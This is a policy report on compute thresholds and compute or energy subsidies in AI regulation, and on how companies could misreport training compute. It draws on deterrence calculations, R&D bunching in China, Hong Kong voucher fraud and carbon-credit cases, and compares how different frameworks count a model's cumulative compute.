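# Verifying compute use and energy sourcing for AI training, and how compute-based rules can be gamed

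## Rules and payments that depend on training compute and energy

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which developers must carry out safety tests, reporting and security measures. Some governments also subsidise AI computing, and researchers have proposed paying developers who train with less computation or on cleaner electricity. These rules and payments all depend on figures about work done inside private data centres, and the developer usually knows those figures better than anyone else.

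### What a training run consists of

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which engineers arrange in a fixed structure. Training sets the values of those numbers. A computer runs the model on a stretch of text, measures the error in the model's prediction of the next word, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process with more text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 240 billion for OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, according to Faivre and Cen (2026), *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Developers call this first stage pre-training. In shorter stages that follow, they adapt the model to particular tasks (fine-tuning) or reinforce its better answers (reinforcement learning). Training compute excludes inference, the computation used to reply to users after release.

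Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to produce it. This total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

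Developers train AI models on accelerators, chips built for AI work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed it completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models. Ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks. The run would take longer in practice because chips sharing a job spend part of their time waiting for data from one another; at half of peak speed, it would take almost eleven weeks. Newer chips are faster, but developers have used the extra speed for larger runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

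### Why lawmakers count operations

One argument for basing legal rules on compute is that it is a single number, which a developer can estimate before training starts using the planned model size and amount of data. Developers already make this estimate because they have to book chips. A regulator can therefore attach duties to a model before anyone can use it. Capability tests can be run only once the model exists, and Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might adjust the score on a particular test to stay out of scope.

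Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, counting only chip rental at an hourly rate they call rather optimistic. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, cites similar estimates of $7–10 million and $70–100 million by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. At these prices, nobody crosses such a threshold by accident, and students and small firms stay below it. This protection weakens over time because the computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled roughly every two years, which brings a fixed threshold within reach of less wealthy developers.

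Outsiders can verify compute use, at least in principle. A cloud company that rents out accelerators can see how many ran and for how long without looking at the model or its data.

Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to circumvent because a developer who trains with less of it generally gets a weaker model. This is a good argument about the compute a developer actually uses, but it doesn't prevent false reporting. A developer could train with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and report 9 × 10^25 without weakening the model.

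### Duties above a line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first legal threshold in October 2023. It required companies to notify the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, a figure no model on the market had yet reached. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the same figure appears in three state statutes and a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation.

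| Law | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026 to match California |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Signed on 6 July 2026; most provisions start on 1 January 2027 |

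The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" when the total computation across all stages of its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

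Enforcement has only just begun. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that some requests covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and others asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. By that account, the first requests did not check any company's compute figure.

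The threshold itself may not last. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI of three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These outside estimates leave out any model whose developer publishes too little to estimate its compute, so the true numbers may well be higher.

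California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The transparency report must include items such as the release date and supported languages, but not training compute, so a developer can comply without publishing the figure that determines whether its model is covered.

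The legislature foresaw this difficulty and required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must favour definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that others can verify. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, still lists which companies to cover among the design choices California has to make. The state may soon ask for more figures. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, but this is not yet law (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

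Illinois's AI safety law goes further than the laws it was modeled on. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. That requirement does not start until January 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

Critics question whether compute deserves this role. In a 2024 paper that Heim and Koessler set out to answer, the AI researcher Sara Hooker questions compute as a proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones. Maldonado adds that developers can derive a small, capable model from a large one with a fraction of the compute, and that newer reasoning models do much of their computing while they answer.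 Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They accept that compute correlates only loosely with a model's error rate, the error rate with its capabilities, and its capabilities with risk. They defend the threshold only as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, with tests of each model's capabilities then determining the safety measures. They say better measures of danger exist but are much harder to take. This defence works for a harmless model above the threshold, whose developer loses some time and money on assessments. It is weaker for a dangerous model below the threshold, because the filter never selects that model for testing. Only a power to designate individual models, like the EU's, fills that gap.

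### Payments for compute, efficiency and clean power

Unlike a threshold, which burdens the developer, a reward brings in money, and the developer has to file a claim to get it. Several Chinese cities already issue compute vouchers, which refund part of the cost of rented AI computing. US states offer tax incentives to data centres, but Faivre and Cen note that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or attach conditions to theirs, and that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to a data centre's electricity use. If a state makes a tax break conditional on clean energy, the money depends on where the electricity comes from.

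Other rewards are still proposals. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) object that AI companies improve performance by using ever more chips, which prices out universities and small firms and raises emissions. Besides a cap-and-trade scheme, they suggest that governments give credits or subsidies to companies that use clean energy or "minimize FLOPs". They give the idea one sentence and don't name a baseline for judging whether a developer's FLOP count is low. They also describe a variant in which a company pays a deposit before training, in proportion to its energy use, and gets part of it back if it can show that it trained the model more efficiently.

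The direction of the likely misreport depends on how the money or the duty is tied to the figure.

| Rule | What the developer reports | The tempting error |
|---|---|---|
| Duty above a threshold | Total FLOP for a model | Too little |
| Payment per unit of use, such as a voucher | Computing bought or used | Too much |
| Payment for efficiency | FLOP in relation to some result | A better ratio: too few FLOP, or too good a result |
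| Payment for clean power | Source of the electricity | A cleaner origin than the real one |

Compute thresholds encourage developers to underreport compute, while vouchers encourage them to overreport it. If the agencies running the two programs compare records, a company that claimed a large voucher for a training run will have trouble reporting the same run as small to avoid the threshold. Comparing records provides no such check when a threshold is combined with a payment for efficiency, because a low FLOP count helps the developer under both.

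### What a claim for payment has to establish

Before an authority can safely pay, it needs to know how much compute a training run used, which model the run was for, who used the compute, and where the electricity came from.

No agreed standard for measuring training compute existed when Heim and Koessler wrote. With training compute growing fourfold a year, they considered the exact method not critical. That is reasonable for a threshold, because a 20 per cent error matters only for a model close to it. But when a scheme pays per unit of compute, a 20 per cent overstatement gets every claimant 20 per cent more money, whatever the size of the run.

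Tying the compute to a model is harder. An invoice for accelerators shows that chips ran, but the same chips may have trained one model and served another's users. Faivre and Cen describe a similar problem with taxing electricity. Utilities already meter it, but it is hard to tell how much is used for AI. Their example is a search engine whose results indirectly generate data that later trains a model.

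Without a rule on who may claim, two companies could collect for the same training run, because one company may own the building, another rent out the chips and a third develop the model. A company could also spread its claims over subsidiaries, which is presumably why SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together.

An electricity meter records how many kilowatt-hours a building drew, but not whether a wind farm or a gas plant generated them, because the grid mixes the output of every plant connected to it. Claims to clean power therefore rest on contracts and certificates.

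## What a false report is worth

Whether a company gains by misreporting its compute or energy sources depends mostly on its chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty.

### When lying pays

Suppose a company files a false claim and gains G, which may be a subsidy or the cost of a duty it avoids. The authority catches the claim with probability p, and the company must then repay G and pay a fine of m times G. With probability 1 − p it keeps G. If the authority does catch it, the repayment cancels the gain and the fine leaves the company mG out of pocket. On average it earns

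(1 − p) × G − p × m × G = G × [1 − p(1 + m)]

This is positive whenever p is below 1/(1 + m), and a company that cares only about money will then lie.

| Penalty | Lying pays when p is below | Average result of a false $1 million claim if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment only (m = 0) | 100% | $800,000 gain |
| Repayment and a 50% fine (m = 0.5) | 67% | $700,000 gain |
| Repayment and a ninefold fine (m = 9) | 10% | $1,000,000 loss |

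If a company caught lying only has to repay what it gained, it loses nothing by trying, so lying is profitable unless the authority catches every false claim. If the company must also pay a fine of 50 per cent of the gain, the authority has to catch two false claims out of three to remove the profit. With a fine of nine times the gain, it has to catch one in ten.

The condition no longer contains G, so it depends only on p and m, and p is usually much lower than the audit rate. If an authority audits 30 per cent of claims and its auditors recognise half of the false ones they audit, p is 15 per cent, and the fine has to exceed 5.7 times the gain. Small exaggerations are the hardest to catch. An auditor who can estimate a run's compute only to within 20 per cent will mistake a 10 per cent overstatement for an honest difference in method, so p is close to zero for that claim however many audits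 the authority does.

A company that files repeated claims can be deterred with a smaller fine, provided that the authority reopens its earlier claims when it catches a false one. If the authority has a 5 per cent chance of catching each false claim, a company that files ten has a 40 per cent chance of being caught at least once. If it must then repay the gain from all ten, a fine of 1.5 times that total is enough to deter it. For a single false claim, the fine on top of repayment would have to be nineteen times the gain.

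Real companies also fear prosecution and bad publicity, which have the same effect as a larger m. A shell company with no assets can pay neither the fine nor the repayment, which has the same effect as a smaller m. An authority that checks claims before paying them avoids this problem, since it has no money to recover.

If the company also spends c on forged logs or a cooperative supplier, lying is profitable only when p is below (1 − c/G)/(1 + m). A fixed c deters small false claims more than large ones.

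Heim and Koessler expect the loss of capability to deter circumvention, but a developer loses capability only if it really trains with less compute. One that misreports its compute need only falsify the record.

The difference matters even more for a reward than for a threshold. Suppose a government pays $1 million to any developer that cuts the compute of a training run by a fifth, but the weaker model would lose the developer $3 million in sales. No honest developer will make the cut for the money. The applicants will be developers that lie and developers that would have used less compute anyway, perhaps because they had found a better algorithm.

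### Notches and bunching

When payment is proportional to the reported figure, a 3 per cent lie changes the payment by 3 per cent. Many rules instead have a notch, a point where a small change in the reported figure causes a jump in payment or duty. One example is the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that used 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP can avoid the presumption of systemic risk, and the duties that come with it, by under-reporting its compute by about 3 per cent. A company near a notch can gain a lot from a lie small enough to pass for measurement error.

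Reports tend to pile up just on the favourable side of a notch and thin out on the other side, which economists call bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the figures well away from the notch, extend the curve across it, and compare the result with the actual reports. A pile-up shows that companies responded to the rule, but some may have responded honestly, by changing what they do.

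*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) separates the two responses. It studies InnoCom, a Chinese programme that cuts the corporate tax rate to 15 per cent for high-tech firms whose spending on research and development (R&D) exceeds a set share of sales. Since 2008 the normal rate has been 25 per cent, and the required share has been 3 per cent for large firms, 4 for medium ones and 6 for small ones.

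Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan, taxable profit of 30 million and R&D spending of 2.9 per cent of sales. Another 300,000 yuan of R&D would bring it to 3 per cent and save it 3 million yuan in tax. If it reports 300,000 yuan of office costs as R&D instead, it saves the same 3 million without doing any more research.

Chen and colleagues used the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Reported R&D bunched at 3, 4 and 6 per cent, and each size group bunched only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned firms, which had their own low tax rates before 2008, did not bunch until the reform removed those rates. The programme raised reported R&D in 2011, within the range of R&D spending it affected, by about 25 per cent among large firms, 17 per cent among medium firms and 10 per cent among small ones.

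The relabelling showed up elsewhere in the firms' accounts. Chinese accounting rules count R&D as an administrative expense, along with salaries, travel and office equipment. If the extra R&D were all real, other administrative expenses should not change at the notch. Instead they dropped there by 0.8 per cent of sales for large firms, about a quarter of the R&D these firms needed to qualify. The drop was 1.4 per cent of sales for small firms and 1.3 per cent for medium firms.

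The authors use a model of how firms choose between real research and relabelling to estimate that 24.2 per cent of reported R&D was relabelled. They acknowledge that the true share could be smaller, because some firms may have moved money from other uses into real research or begun to count research they had previously overlooked.

Firms did not appear to manipulate their sales figures, although understating sales would also have raised the ratio. China's value-added tax gives the tax authority invoice records from each firm's customers and suppliers, so a false sales figure would conflict with other companies' records. Nobody outside the firm records whether an engineer's salary was for research or administration.

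A compute claim has a similar weak point, because a cloud invoice does not show whether the rented chips were training a model or serving users. If a rule pays for only one of these uses, we should expect some claimants to report the other use as the one that qualifies.

Chen and colleagues also found a case for notches. In their simulations, a tax credit proportional to R&D stimulated research at lower cost than a notch when firms had little incentive to relabel, but a notch could do better when relabelling was common. Every firm with some R&D can claim a proportional credit, so auditors have to cover many claims. InnoCom required firms to apply and pass a special audit, so the tax authority could concentrate on fewer claims. In the terms used above, a notch raises G for the firms near it but can also raise p. The rise in p depends on the authority actually carrying out the audits, and on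 their being accurate enough to distinguish 2.9 per cent from 3.

### When the supplier helps to fake the claim

China's invoice records worked as a check because a firm's customers had no reason to lie for it. A subsidy can give a firm's supplier such a reason. Hong Kong's Technology Voucher Programme, which was designed much like compute vouchers, paid three-quarters of the cost of technology projects, up to HK$600,000 per applicant, and applicants paid the rest. It stopped taking applications at the end of 2024.

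The applicant pays a quarter of the invoice, which is supposed to protect the government by giving the applicant a reason to refuse an inflated price. This protection fails if the supplier secretly returns the applicant's quarter. Suppose a service is worth HK$300,000 and the supplier invoices HK$400,000. The subsidy is then HK$300,000, which covers the service's full value, and the applicant gets it for free once the supplier returns the other HK$100,000. If the invoice is higher still, the supplier and applicant can share the extra subsidy.

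In one suspected fraud, no service was provided either. Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission arrested 24 people in January 2026 on suspicion of defrauding the programme (ICAC, 2026). It alleges that they persuaded relatives and friends to set up shell companies, which never bought any of the equipment. It also alleges that they bribed a bank manager, an accounting manager and an insurance agent, who helped to open accounts and falsify accounting and pension records so that the companies seemed to be doing normal business. The six suppliers involved had taken part in about 470 applications worth more than HK$100 million.

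The bank account, the accounts and the pension contributions would normally count as separate pieces of evidence. If the allegations are true, all of them had the same author, and an official who compared them would have found that they agreed perfectly. The officials who ran the programme became suspicious because several suppliers kept appearing in different applications, a pattern that an official examining one claim at a time would not see.

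The authorities were able to hold back HK$94 million of the money because they had not yet paid it out. Criminal cases have so far covered much less. On 16 October 2026 the commission charged five people with conspiracy to defraud over subsidies of a little more than HK$1.6 million, the Hong Kong newspaper am730 reported. The court has not reached a verdict. The alleged conduct began in October 2019, seven years before the charges.

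In a second case against suppliers in the same programme, Hong Kong's Competition Commission alleges that two suppliers wrote or controlled the price quotations of two supposed rivals in 380 applications between 2019 and 2024, so that their own offers would win. According to Sing Tao Headline's *競委會入稟競爭事務審裁處 控三企業兩男子涉合謀騙6000萬科技券資助* (2026), the rivals had lent the suppliers their quotation templates, electronic signatures, company stamps and email logins. The government had approved about HK$60 million for these applications. One of the rivals has agreed to admit liability.

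This case began when officials referred a single suspicious application to the Competition Commission, which asked for others and found the pattern. The Hong Kong Government's *Innovation and Technology Commission and Competition Commission collaborate to combat anti-competitive conduct* (2026) presents the referral as evidence that the checks work, and adds that officials withheld some payments. The checks did catch this case, but the applications stretched over five years, and nobody knows how many similar ones passed.

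A claimant may also try to lower p directly. Prosecutors have charged six people over a sister scheme that paid half the cost of basic digital tools for small firms. The Standard's *Ex-Cyberport entrepreneurship head among 6 charged by ICAC* reports the allegation that a manager at the body running the scheme accepted flights, handbags and a smartphone from a supplier. Prosecutors say the manager sped up payments and cut short the investigation of complaints in return. The case involves at least 400 applications and about HK$20 million, and the defendants have not yet entered pleas.

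Fraudsters can stage physical evidence too. Washakie Renewable Energy, a company in Utah, claimed more than $1 billion in US tax credits for renewable fuel during the 2010s, and the Internal Revenue Service paid out about $511 million. The company's managers and their partners forged production records. They also moved fuel through pipelines, and shipped some abroad and back, to make it look newly produced. An inspector who checked whether a shipment had taken place would have found that it had. In 2023 a federal court sentenced the company's chief executive to 18 years in prison and a business partner to 40. The prospect of such long sentences had not deterred them. A company can fake a compute claim in the same way, by running chips on worthless calculations to produce genuine power readings.

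### An AI cap-and-trade scheme

A company can profit from some rules without lying, because those rules reward something it can produce more of. The cap-and-trade scheme that Bornstein and Bedi proposed in January 2026 is likely to become such a rule if each company's allowances are based on its own compute use.

In their scheme a government gives large AI companies free allowances every year. A company that needs fewer than it received can sell the rest or save them for later, one that needs more must buy them, and one that exceeds its allowances pays a heavy penalty. Each company's allocation is

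A = O × B × C

O is the company's output. B is a benchmark for how much energy an efficient company uses per unit of output. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the government can raise for a company that runs on hydropower, for example, or lower for one that burns fossil fuels or broke the rules the year before. In a carbon market for steelmakers, O would be tonnes of steel and B the carbon dioxide released per tonne. For AI, Bornstein and Bedi measure O in FLOP and B in watts per FLOP, but a watt is a rate of energy use, so B has to mean energy per FLOP for the formula to work. A company that uses energy E per FLOP can then run F = A/E FLOP. If it uses 20 per cent less energy per FLOP than the benchmark and C is 1, it can run 25 per cent more FLOP than its recorded output, or sell the difference.

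The scheme caps inference but not training. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all compute would harm research, and they argue that inference earns most of the revenue and plays an outsized role in emissions. The scheme would not reduce the training compute that the legal thresholds count. They roughly estimate that OpenAI's inference takes about 10^27 FLOP a year and that the largest training runs are approaching the same number. Both uses are very large and run on the same kind of chip, so a company could gain by relabelling one as the other.

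The authors support the proposal with a short model of one company in one year. The company chooses x, the number of FLOP it uses. More compute lowers the model's error, which they write as x^(−k), where k is a positive constant. Each FLOP costs a. The company maximises

u = −x^(−k) − a × x

It keeps adding compute until the next FLOP improves the model by exactly what it costs, which happens at

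x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With trading, every FLOP the company runs uses up an allowance that it could have sold at a price b. The cost of a FLOP becomes a + b, and the optimum becomes

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The company sells F − x*, or buys the shortfall if this is negative. Since b is positive, the company always computes less than it would without the scheme. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, compute falls 29 per cent, from 10 units to 7.1.

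The formula for x* does not include F, the number of free allowances, so a generous allocation makes the company richer without changing how much it computes. This holds only if F is fixed in advance, as in a single-year model. But O is the company's own FLOP use, and the paper's example is the EU carbon market, which updates output with a two-year rolling average. Under that rule, computing more this year gives the company more allowances next year.

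The effect on the optimum takes a few steps to work out. Suppose the government sets O each year equal to the company's use in the year before. One extra FLOP today costs the company an allowance worth b. It also adds 1 to next year's O and therefore B × C to next year's allocation, which is enough energy for BC/E FLOP. The company can sell those at b each. If it values a dollar next year at d dollars today, they are worth dbBC/E now. The net price of a permit is then

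b − dbBC/E = b × (1 − dBC/E)

and this replaces b in the formula for x*. The table uses k = 1, a = b = 0.01, C = 1 and d = 0.95, and holds a constant to isolate the effect of the allocation rule. Without any scheme the company would use 10 units.

| Allocation rule and company | Net permit price | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances fixed in advance | 0.0100 | 7.1 |
| Updated each year; E is 25% above the benchmark | 0.0024 | 9.0 |
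| Updated each year; E equals the benchmark | 0.0005 | 9.8 |
| Updated each year; E is 20% below the benchmark | −0.0019 | 11.1 |

For a company at the benchmark, updating removes almost all of the scheme's effect. When E is below dBC, the net price is negative, and the scheme pays the company to compute more than it would without the scheme. These are the efficient companies that the proposal is meant to reward. The assistance factor widens this group. With C at 1.2, a company on hydropower has the same incentive even if it uses up to 14 per cent more energy per FLOP than the benchmark.

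The size of the effect depends on the details. A two-year average delays part of the reward, which lowers the break-even point from 95 to 93 per cent of the benchmark. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall over time, which would also weaken the incentive. Even if it fell by 10 per cent a year, though, the company in the last row would still face a slightly negative price. The EU changes a plant's free allocation only when its average output has moved by more than 15 per cent. Under that rule a company would earn nothing for a small increase in compute but a good deal for a slightly larger one, so the scheme would have a notch too.

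The scheme also lacks a firm cap, because total allowances grow with total FLOP. And it penalises the kind of efficiency that the authors praise in the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose techniques reach strong results with less computation. If a company used such techniques to halve the FLOP needed for each answer and kept the same number of users, it would have half the recorded output and later receive half the allowances.

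False reporting costs a company even less than wasted computing. If the authority checks the company's energy use at the meter but takes O from the company's own report, every invented FLOP earns allowances without using electricity. It also makes the company look more efficient, because the same energy appears to have produced more output.

A company with a negative permit price gains by relabelling training as inference, while one with a positive price gains by relabelling inference as training. An auditor would have to know each company's E to know which relabelling to look for.

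### Paying for waste

Chemical companies once had an incentive to produce more of a powerful greenhouse gas because a carbon-credit scheme rewarded them for destroying it. The gas, HFC-23, forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a factory in a developing country could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell those credits to polluters elsewhere. Each tonne destroyed earned thousands of credits, which could be worth far more than the cost of destroying it.

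*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) compared periods when the same kind of plant could claim credits with periods when it could not. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when no credits were available. Their refrigerant output also seemed to follow the crediting rules.

Russian plants offer a clearer before-and-after comparison. Under a related Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation, they earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another potent gas, sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported on a study of the plants by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss. At one plant, waste SF6 was 2 per cent of useful SF6 before the plant could earn credits, and 16.9 per cent between 2008 and 2010, when it could. The plants' output of useful products did not rise to match the increase in waste.

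Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million too many credits. At the 2008 price of more than €20 each, these would have been worth over €560 million, though the price had fallen below €1 by 2015. The host country decided whether to ask for international supervision, and only 3 per cent of the scheme's credits came from projects that had it.

An auditor who visited these plants would have confirmed that they had destroyed the gas. The audit inequality does not help here, because p is the chance of catching a false statement, and a true report of unnecessary waste contains no false statement.

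Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* describes a study by the research institute Resources for the Future of 12 HFC-23 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. The study found that the projects had little effect on net emissions, because real reductions that earned no credit nearly balanced the excess credits. That is an average across the 12 projects, which don't include the Russian plants, and individual factories may still have had a strong incentive to create waste. A similar average would do little to reassure a government that pays for compute efficiency if the excess payments went to companies that had gamed the rule.

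False reports do wider damage when credits are tradable, because buyers use the false credits to justify real emissions. The Stockholm Environment Institute's summary *joint implementation undermined global climate ambition study finds* estimates that Joint Implementation credits for about 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide may not represent real reductions. Buyers used almost two-thirds of the scheme's credits in the EU carbon market. The institute estimates that this may have reduced emission cuts there by about 400 million tonnes, roughly a third of what the market required between 2013 and 2020. In an AI scheme, a company that bought allowances obtained through inflated FLOP counts would use them to justify running its own chips.

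Schneider proposed a strict benchmark for the waste gas a plant could claim, so that its credits would no longer depend on its own record of waste. This removes the reward for making more waste per tonne of refrigerant, but a plant can still earn more by making more refrigerant. Bornstein and Bedi's formula has the same gap, because B limits the energy per FLOP but O grows with every FLOP the company runs. A government could close the gap by fixing O from a period before it announced the scheme, which would restore the full permit price b. Fast-growing companies would then have to buy allowances for all their growth, and new ones would start with none. Bornstein and Bedi let allowances rise with output to avoid this cost, which they expect would drive AI companies abroad.

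## Which computation counts toward a model's total

Two honest developers can do identical work and report different compute totals because one counts more of that work toward the finished model. A finished model rarely comes out of a single run. The developer may have another model write some of the training text, train a third to grade answers, abandon a few runs that went badly, and merge the models from the remaining runs.

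The EU AI Act calls the total that counts toward its threshold cumulative compute. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, this total includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that a model writes). The recital doesn't specify how to treat failed runs, graders or borrowed models.

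### Where to draw the line

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including compute used directly to update its parameters. They exclude testing, research that helped only by teaching people something, and calculations repeated to save memory. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A law that amended the AI Act in July 2026 did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The AI Office expects to use its formal powers only where technical talks with a company fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Companies and officials will therefore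 probably settle many borderline cases in private.

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposes a narrower boundary. It counts a job if the job directly updated the final model's parameters or created training inputs that depend on the model's current state. It would let a developer leave out jobs that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the authority asks for them.

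In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends leaving out discarded runs and accepting approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that the Forum's exclusions would let developers omit much of their work. They would count all the compute a developer uses to make a model, whether or not it affected the final parameters. They exempt only open models and datasets that the developer got free from others, and work done purely to reduce risks to society.

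### One model, three totals

A hypothetical developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model, including training on synthetic data. Another model uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate that data, which the developer keeps private. Reinforcement learning takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and abandoned trial runs take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Job (in units of 10^24 FLOP) | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
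|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Abandoned runs | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 12.5 |
| Above 10^25? | No | Yes | Yes |

The Forum's brief contains no rule on synthetic data, so a company that followed it could defend either 8 or 11.

The margins each scheme allows make it even less clear which models cross the threshold. The Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate its compute by any method, provided it believes the result is accurate within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. If this developer's best estimate were 8.5 × 10^24, the true figure of 11 × 10^24 would still be within the margin. Under the JRC study's 20 per cent allowance, a developer could use almost 1.25 × 10^25 and count only 10^25. Erben and colleagues defend the allowance by arguing that thresholds deal in tenfold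 differences, but the invented model is close enough to the threshold for the allowance to matter.

### Data and grades from other models

Synthetic data causes the largest gap in the table. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate it because a developer can reuse a dataset to train any number of models, just as it can reuse text that people wrote. They also argue that an auditor can hardly tell which passages in a dataset came from a model, let alone which model, and they want to avoid giving a company that makes its own data a higher total than one that buys the same data. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 names synthetic data generation, which suggests that this compute should count.

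The European Commission follows the recital for private data but exempts publicly accessible data, because others may be unable to distinguish it from the rest of the public internet. In the invented case, the developer could truthfully lower its total from 11 to 8 by publishing its dataset, though competitors would then have the data. Casper and colleagues would not allow the deduction, since they exempt only what a developer gets from others. They suggest that regulators also count the compute used to make any model or dataset that the developer released openly within, say, the six months before the project began.

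The developer can also lower its total without publishing anything. Suppose it generated ten samples for each one it kept. The Commission counts the compute used for the rejected samples, reasoning that the developer needed them to find the good ones. It doesn't count failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. If the developer describes the rejected nine-tenths as failed experiments, its total falls by 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to 8.3 × 10^24. To check that description, an auditor would have to work out what the engineers intended when they ran the job.

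Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the student took 3 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, the student's total is 3 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's training compute if the same developer had trained both models, for a total of 3.3 × 10^25. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but according to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek had used as a teacher.

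The Commission's exemption is hard to reconcile with another part of its guidelines. The exemption applies even where teacher and student are the same model, yet the Commission also treats all of a provider's work after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundary. A distilled version of a covered model would therefore be covered too, but under the exemption alone it could fall below the compute threshold. A developer will prefer the exemption, particularly if it never released the teacher.

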